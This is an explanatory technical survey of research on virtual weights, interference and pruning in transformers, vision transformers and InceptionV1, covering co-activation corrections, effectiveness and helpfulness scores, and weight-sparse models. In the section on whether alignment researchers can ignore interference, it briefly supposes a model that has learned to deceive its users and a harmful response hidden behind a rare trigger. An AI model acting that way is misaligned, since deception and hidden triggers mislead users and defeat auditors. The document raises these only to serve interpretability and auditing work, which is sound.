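For Q, the average of $a_j a_i$ is 5 × 8 × 4 / 1,000 = 0.16. Dividing by 0.05 gives 3.2, and multiplying by the weight of 0.5 gives 1.6.

Both corrections remove P, which has the largest positive weight but never fires with the target. The same thing happened in the earlier ReLU example, where a neuron was always inactive when its source was active. TWERA also separates Q from R, which ERA can't do.

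S ranks first on both measures despite its tiny weight, but it fires equally on every token, so it acts as a constant and doesn't explain when the target fires. T has a large and real effect, but because it silences the target, the two are never active together, and T looks just like P. Ameisen and colleagues report both problems, finding that many extremely small virtual weights had high TWERA values and that the method handled inhibition badly.

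For the game feature, ranking by TWERA brought up many more sensible connections. It kept "Ultimate frisbee" and dropped many unrelated concepts. This is encouraging, but features that fire on the same text usually have related meanings, so a ranking that relies heavily on co-activation would look sensible even if the weights were noise. Comparing it with a ranking by co-activation alone would show how much the weights add.

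*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) applies a similar correction to sparse autoencoders. It measures interference using both the overlap between two directions and how the data activate them, and reports that this measure reveals interactions that overlap alone does not reveal.

Another solution is to study fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues selected the features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems. This left 2,931 features in the 18-layer model, and most of the virtual weights among them were interpretable without correction.

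### Unused weights

To find out how common interference is, Ameisen and colleagues took 1,000 features involved in addition and calculated all their virtual weights to and from other features. They checked which pairs of features were ever active together in about 150 million tokens. Very few of the pairs with the smallest weights were ever active together. More surprisingly, a significant share of the pairs with the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, were never active together.

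The paper describes the result as suggestive, since 150 million tokens may not include the rare texts where a connection matters. The evidence is even weaker for negative weights, because a strong inhibitory connection can itself prevent two features from firing together.

The sources disagree about which model this finding came from. The appendix to *Circuit Tracing* discusses it as evidence of interference in the 18-layer model. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, say it came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, then measure the effect of individual weights in a one-layer transformer.

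### Whether alignment researchers can ignore interference

If interference weights are noise, researchers could discard them and read the rest as the model's real circuits. Olah and colleagues think this is probably acceptable for alignment, or at least that interference weights matter much less for alignment than real ones. But they write that they are "not fully convinced", and that understanding a whole model from its weights may depend on whether interference weights can be discarded.

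The argument for ignoring interference weights is that training preserves whatever lowers the loss. If a model has learned to deceive its users, for example, the circuits responsible should consist of weights that help lower the loss. Interference weights vary randomly between training runs, so they are unlikely to contain an organised strategy.

One objection is that interference weights are still part of the model and can change what it does. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests that ordinary training reduces average interference, while training against attacks reduces the worst case, though it offers this as intuition, not proof. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025)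 reports the interference effects it predicted in small vision transformers and treats them as a safety concern. An attacker might write a prompt that makes two features fire together even if they never did so in 150 million tokens.

Rare behaviour is a harder problem, because both co-activation and ΔL are averages over data. Suppose removing a weight would raise the loss by 10 on one input in a million and have no effect on the rest. Its ΔL is 0.00001, a tenth of the cutoff in the toy model, so the test would classify it as interference. Some behaviour that alignment researchers most want to find, such as a harmful response to an unusual trigger, could be that rare. A lower cutoff would catch this weight, but measuring such a small effect reliably would take far more data, and the test would still miss the weight if the trigger never appeared in that data.

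## Tests of weight products in trained models, 2025 and 2026

Unlike the toy models, models trained on real text or photographs have no known correct circuit to compare with. In 2025 and 2026, several groups instead tested whether large products of weights matter by removing parts of such models and measuring what changed.

### A one-layer transformer with 331 million virtual weights

Turner and colleagues trained a language model small enough that they could calculate all its virtual weights. It has four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a residual stream 256 wide, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and about 2.9 million parameters. They left out layer normalisation, which makes the virtual weights exact, and replaced the MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features. A separate correction to the logits offsets the transcoder's errors, so the expanded model makes the same predictions as the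 original.

Its units are tokens, positions in the text, transcoder features and logits. Six families of virtual weights connect them:

| Family | What each weight measures | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | Effect of the current token or position on a possible next token | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | Effect of a feature on a possible next token | 16.8 million |
| Tokens to features | Effect of the current token or position on a feature | 21.0 million |
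| Tokens to logits, through attention | Effect of an attended token or position on a possible next token | 83.9 million |
| Tokens to features, through attention | Effect of an attended token or position on a feature | 83.9 million |
| Tokens to tokens (QK) | How strongly one token or position makes a head attend to another | 104.9 million |

In the last three families, each attention head has its own set of weights. The total is about 331 million weights, more than a hundred times the original number of parameters, because each pair of units now has its own weight instead of sharing the 256 dimensions of the stream.

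### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues gave weights two scores. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[a^\top F a\right], \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

Here *a* lists how much the weight adds to each logit, and *p* lists the probability the model gives each possible next token. The variance counts each logit in proportion to its probability. If a weight added the same amount to every logit, the probabilities would not change and the variance would be zero. *F* is the Fisher information matrix. The formula approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

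For a weight *w* that affects only logit *j*, the formula becomes

$$\tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right]$$

where *s* is the activation of the source, which is 1 for a token that is present. Take a weight of 2 from one token to a possible next token. If the model gives the second token a probability of 0.5, the weight scores ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5 at that point in the text. If the probability is 0.0001, the score is only 0.0002, although the weight is the same size.

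Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when a weight is set to zero, the same measure as ΔL in the toy model. For a weight to a single logit, it equals

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\right) + s\,w\;1(j = t)\right]$$

where *t* is the token that actually comes next. With a weight of 2 and a probability of 0.5, removing the weight raises the loss by 1.43 if token *j* does come next, and lowers it by 0.57 if it doesn't. The weight is therefore helpful on balance only if the token comes next more than about 28% of the time.

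These losses are in nats, which are based on natural logarithms. Assigning equal probability to all 4,096 tokens would give a loss of 8.32 nats per token, and the trained model's loss on new text was 3.38.

One pass over about 537 million tokens was enough to estimate the effectiveness of every weight. Estimating helpfulness takes more data, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. To survey the whole model, Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness for random samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

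They regard the earlier co-activation scores, ERA and TWERA, as rough substitutes for effectiveness and find that the values are quite similar. One improvement is that an inhibitory weight, which can silence a feature, can now get a high score, because they recalculate the feature's activation without that weight. The co-activation scores give a weight that silences a feature zero.

### Large weights that mislead and large weights that don't

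The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where "E" follows the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit raises the logit for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The first term in the helpfulness formula is therefore always negative and the second is always zero, so removing this weight can only lower the loss.

Turner and colleagues attribute the weight to superposition, and the formula supports this explanation. If training could adjust this weight independently, every occurrence of "IN" would lower it. The weight can stay large and positive because it shares the stream's 256 dimensions with millions of other weights that training must also fit.

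The weight from "IN" to "utions" does little damage, because other paths through the model make "utions" very unlikely after "IN". Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top weights also lead to plausible upper-case endings.

This is stronger evidence of interference than the earlier results from language models. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so a badly identified feature can't explain the strange weight.

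A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to whether it is helpful. One transcoder feature responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights lead to the East Asian full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. These weights are helpful, and ranking by effectiveness instead of size hardly changes the list. Another feature responds to word endings in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights, which lead to Arabic-script tokens, are ineffective and harmful. Ranking by effectiveness moves them down, though other harmful weights remain among the helpful ones near the top.

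The weights of a feature for line breaks in code have a different problem. The largest positive weights from the input come from positions, and they wrongly suggest that the feature fires at certain places in a document. Position also reaches the feature through the attention heads, and the two contributions nearly cancel. Turner and colleagues plotted one against the other across 271 texts and found a slope of −0.993. The sum was roughly constant and never supplied more than about 30% of the input that the feature needs to fire.

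Both sets of weights are correct, but either one alone is misleading. The opposite happens in InceptionV1's boundary detector, where the separate paths matter and summing them obscures them.

The most effective weights explain the line-break feature better. They are negative from spaces and other whitespace and weakly positive from the line break itself. The attention heads signal whether the surrounding text is code, about equally strongly for line breaks and other whitespace. Because of the negative weights, other whitespace needs a much stronger signal to activate the feature, so the feature fires strongly only on line breaks.

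### Pruning the expanded model

Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from across the whole model's range of effectiveness. The least effective weights had almost no effect on the loss. Weights in the middle of the range were a mix of helpful and harmful, and those at the top were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times as high as any harmful weight. Ranking by raw size gave a smaller gap, and only in some families.

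They then removed weights from the expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured its loss on text that it had not seen:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

Removing the smallest weights first did worse at every level. It also did worse within every family except the negative weights from features to logits.

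So most virtual weights in this model barely affect its predictions, and size is a poor way to identify which ones. But removing 70% of them still leaves the expanded model with 34 times as many weights as the original has parameters. Removing 99% reduces the count to roughly the original number, but makes the predictions much worse.

A better score probably wouldn't help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. The share was still tens of percent when counting only weights whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero, but most of them help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.43% of the weights (about 8 million) could preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but preserving 99% would take 13.6%.

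These estimates add up weights measured one at a time. Arora and colleagues' learned ranking, which tests weights in sets, might allow more pruning.

Turner and colleagues think the remaining model is dense because tokens and features are the wrong units. Suppose 1,000 tokens end words and 1,000 others begin them, and the model has learned that a beginning tends to follow an ending. With tokens as units, this rule takes a million weights, each slightly helpful. With one unit for endings and another for beginnings, it would take 2,000 weights to connect the tokens to these units and one more to connect the two units. The transcoder also has some features that respond to several unrelated things, and the attention heads probably do too.

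The experiment was limited to a tiny model, whose loss was still falling when training stopped. The incomplete training could matter, because in the harder toy model, useful and useless weights no longer overlapped in size after training to convergence. Editing the original model's parameters also cannot produce the pruned model, because each parameter contributes to a huge number of virtual weights and no edit removes just one of them.

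### Ablations in vision transformers

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) tested larger models and removed whole features instead of single weights. They studied three vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process each patch as a token. The three were the image half of CLIP, a model trained on ImageNet's labels, and DINO, which learns from images without labels. For each one, they trained a cross-layer transcoder with 6,144 features per layer.

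They multiplied the virtual weight between each pair of features by the share of inputs on which both are active:

$$\hat V_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[1(a_i > 0)\,1(a_j > 0)\right] V_{ij}$$

This correction is simpler than ERA, which also takes into account how strongly the source fires.

To test the result, they chose 50 ImageNet classes at random. For each class, they picked the ten features with the highest scores, fixed them at their average activations and measured the model's accuracy. They repeated this with features chosen by raw weight, by co-activation alone and at random:

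| Model | No ablation | Random | Co-activation alone | Raw weights | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Supervised | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

The combined score found the most important features in all three models. For CLIP, the drop of 38 points is larger than the other two drops combined. This helps settle whether the rankings in *Circuit Tracing*, which looked sensible, depended entirely on co-activation. Co-activation alone did much worse than the combined score in CLIP and the supervised model, so the weights also contribute.

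The smaller differences are less convincing. Removing random features raised CLIP's accuracy by 6 points, so a gap of 2 points between raw weights and co-activation could easily be chance. In DINO, the combined score beat raw weights by only 5 points. Random features are also an easy baseline to beat, because most features are inactive on any given image, so removing them changes little.

The test also shows that the chosen features matter, but not that the chosen connections do, because fixing a feature at its average affects everything downstream of it, including its connections to features unrelated to the class. Chen and colleagues add that their transcoders mainly capture paths through MLP layers and reflect attention only indirectly, and that their graphs don't fully capture causal relations.

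Chen and colleagues treat large weights between features that rarely fire together in two conflicting ways. They multiply weights by co-activation because such large weights may be interference, but they also look for such weights as a sign of shortcuts, which are misleading cues that a model relies on. In the supervised model, this search linked freight cars to graffiti and hummingbirds to bird feeders. Earlier research had found the same two shortcuts by other means.

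If these examples are right, a large weight between features that are rarely active together can be part of what the model learned. Discarding all such weights as interference would hide behaviour that an auditor wants to find. The auditor can't tell a shortcut from interference by looking at the weight or the co-activation, and has to remove or add the feature and see whether the prediction changes.

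### The case for reading weights directly

Any correction for co-activation requires data, and the result depends on the data used. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, try to read transcoder features mostly from the weights. Their method, WeightLens, assumes that a connection is meaningful only if it is strong enough to be a statistical outlier. It also assumes that if such connections link a token to a feature and reflect what the feature does, the feature should fire on that token in any context, or with no context.

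WeightLens describes a feature in three steps:

1. Multiply the direction the feature reads by every token's embedding, and keep the outliers. The cutoff is 4 standard deviations from the mean for GPT-2 small, and 4.5 for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
2. Multiply the same direction by the directions that features in earlier layers write. Keep the features beyond 3 standard deviations, and add the tokens that describe them to the list.
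3. Run the model on each listed token by itself, and keep only the tokens that activate the feature.

The last step, which needs the model but no dataset, is important because the cutoff in the second step is low. Gemma's transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer, so if the weights were normally distributed noise, about 20 features in each earlier layer would pass the cutoff by chance.

WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. In a comparison on about 250 features per layer of Gemma, its descriptions were as good as or better than ones that a language model wrote after seeing the texts that activate each feature most. The WeightLens descriptions were especially useful for predicting inputs that would activate a feature. The activation-based descriptions covered more of what each feature responds to, probably because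 many features also depend on context.

These percentages count features for which at least one token passed the final check, so they don't measure the share of outlying connections that are real. Individual cases vary. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma responds to the word "all". Two of its strongest connections to earlier features also appeared when Golimblevskaia and colleagues traced the feature's input on the prompt "The team completed all". But the tokens whose embeddings best matched the feature were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it. In the traced prompt, the embedding of "all" was the largest single contributor.

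The final check can also reject good connections. Another feature, which responds to Python code that draws graphs, has a strong connection to an earlier feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". The connection makes sense, but WeightLens drops those words because they don't activate the later feature by themselves. WeightLens does better in early layers, where many features respond to particular tokens, than in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where features depend more on context.

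The assumption about outliers may be compatible with the "utions" example. The weights from "IN" to the 4,096 logits are roughly normally distributed. The largest of 4,096 normal values is typically about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, which would be below WeightLens's cutoff for tokens. The assumption is harder to reconcile with the finding in *Circuit Tracing* that some of the very largest virtual weights connect features that never fired together. Extreme weights may be more reliable than other large weights, but they still need checking.

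### Connecting pieces of weight matrices

The units don't have to be features. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) divide each weight matrix into simple components. Component *c* reads the input *x* along a direction $v_c$ and writes along a direction $u_c$. Its gate $g_c$ is 1 when it is in use and 0 otherwise, so the amount it writes is $e_c = g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)$. They score the connection from component 1 to a later component 2 by

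$$\mathbb{E}\left[g_2\,e_1\right]\;(u_1 \cdot v_2)$$

The dot product measures alignment, meaning how well the direction component 1 writes matches the direction component 2 reads. The average measures how much component 1 contributes when component 2 is active. A pair with an alignment of 0.8 and an average contribution of 0.01 scores 0.008, while a pair with an alignment of 0.1 and an average contribution of 0.5 scores 0.05. The formula has the same form as ERA, with components in place of features.

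Cao and colleagues divided all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 components and tested the score on a circuit researchers already understood. The circuit completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and one of its attention heads helps the model avoid repeating "John". A component for repeated names and an induction component, both from earlier heads, scored among the strongest inputs to that head, as expected from the known circuit.

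Cao and colleagues also deleted a pair of components from the head's query and key weights, which greatly weakened its attention at the relevant position. This edits the model itself, whereas a single virtual weight can't be edited. However, they checked only selected connections, in a circuit where they knew what to expect. Ranking the same connections by alignment alone would show how much the joint-use factor adds.

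### Training models with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with most weights fixed at zero, instead of sorting useful weights from useless ones after training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. On simple Python tasks, the circuits they extracted were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with the same loss. One circuit, which closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark, has nine connections. Sparser models are less capable for their size, and Gao and colleagues call them extremely inefficient to train and run.

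A small circuit can still misrepresent the full model. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori repeated the main experiments and found that the extraction procedure could produce a circuit even for a nonsense task, such as predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Some units also had a different role in the extracted circuit than in the full model. Drori blames the extraction procedure, not sparse training. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) avoids task-specific circuits and tests whether people can understand single weights across all the training data.

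### What may carry over to InceptionV1

No one seems to have published a test that removes InceptionV1's connections in order of expanded weight and measures the effect. Bozoukov studied the same network in 2025 but used ablation to link features.

The closest test is *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022), in which Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez studied 60 channels in each of several networks, including an Inception network. For each channel, they scored the kernels in earlier layers that could affect it, removed the lowest-scoring ones and measured how well the channel's activations on 2,000 photographs still matched the originals. Scoring kernels by the average size of their weights worked less well than three scores that use gradients.

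This result is evidence against scoring kernels by raw size, but weaker evidence against expanded weights. A kernel's size is the same no matter which channel is under study, so a large kernel gets a high score even if only tiny weights connect it to that channel. An expanded weight would be small in that case because it includes those later weights. The gradient scores also include them, along with the gates and the activity on real images. The experiment doesn't show which of these made the difference.

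Two findings from transformers probably apply to InceptionV1. A large product can describe a connection that the network hardly uses, and measuring activity on real data should help identify such products.

The correction for joint activity needs a change, though, because two neurons in InceptionV1 can both be active while the bottleneck channels between them are inactive. Multiplying the source's activation by the gradient of the target with respect to the source, then averaging over many images, also accounts for whether those channels are active.

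The transformer's numbers are less likely to carry over to InceptionV1. The one-layer transformer compresses 4,096 features into 256 dimensions, a factor of 16, while the bottleneck before mixed3b's 5×5 branch compresses 256 channels into 32, a factor of 8. The lower ratio might mean less interference in InceptionV1, but its polysemantic neurons are a separate problem. We can't infer from the transformer that 70% of InceptionV1's expanded weights are dispensable.

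A direct test would take little compute, because there are only 256 × 96 = 24,576 pairs of channels between mixed3a and that branch, and each ablation would require rerunning two convolutions. A researcher could use a few thousand photographs to measure the direct influence between the channels in every pair and compare it with the expanded weight.
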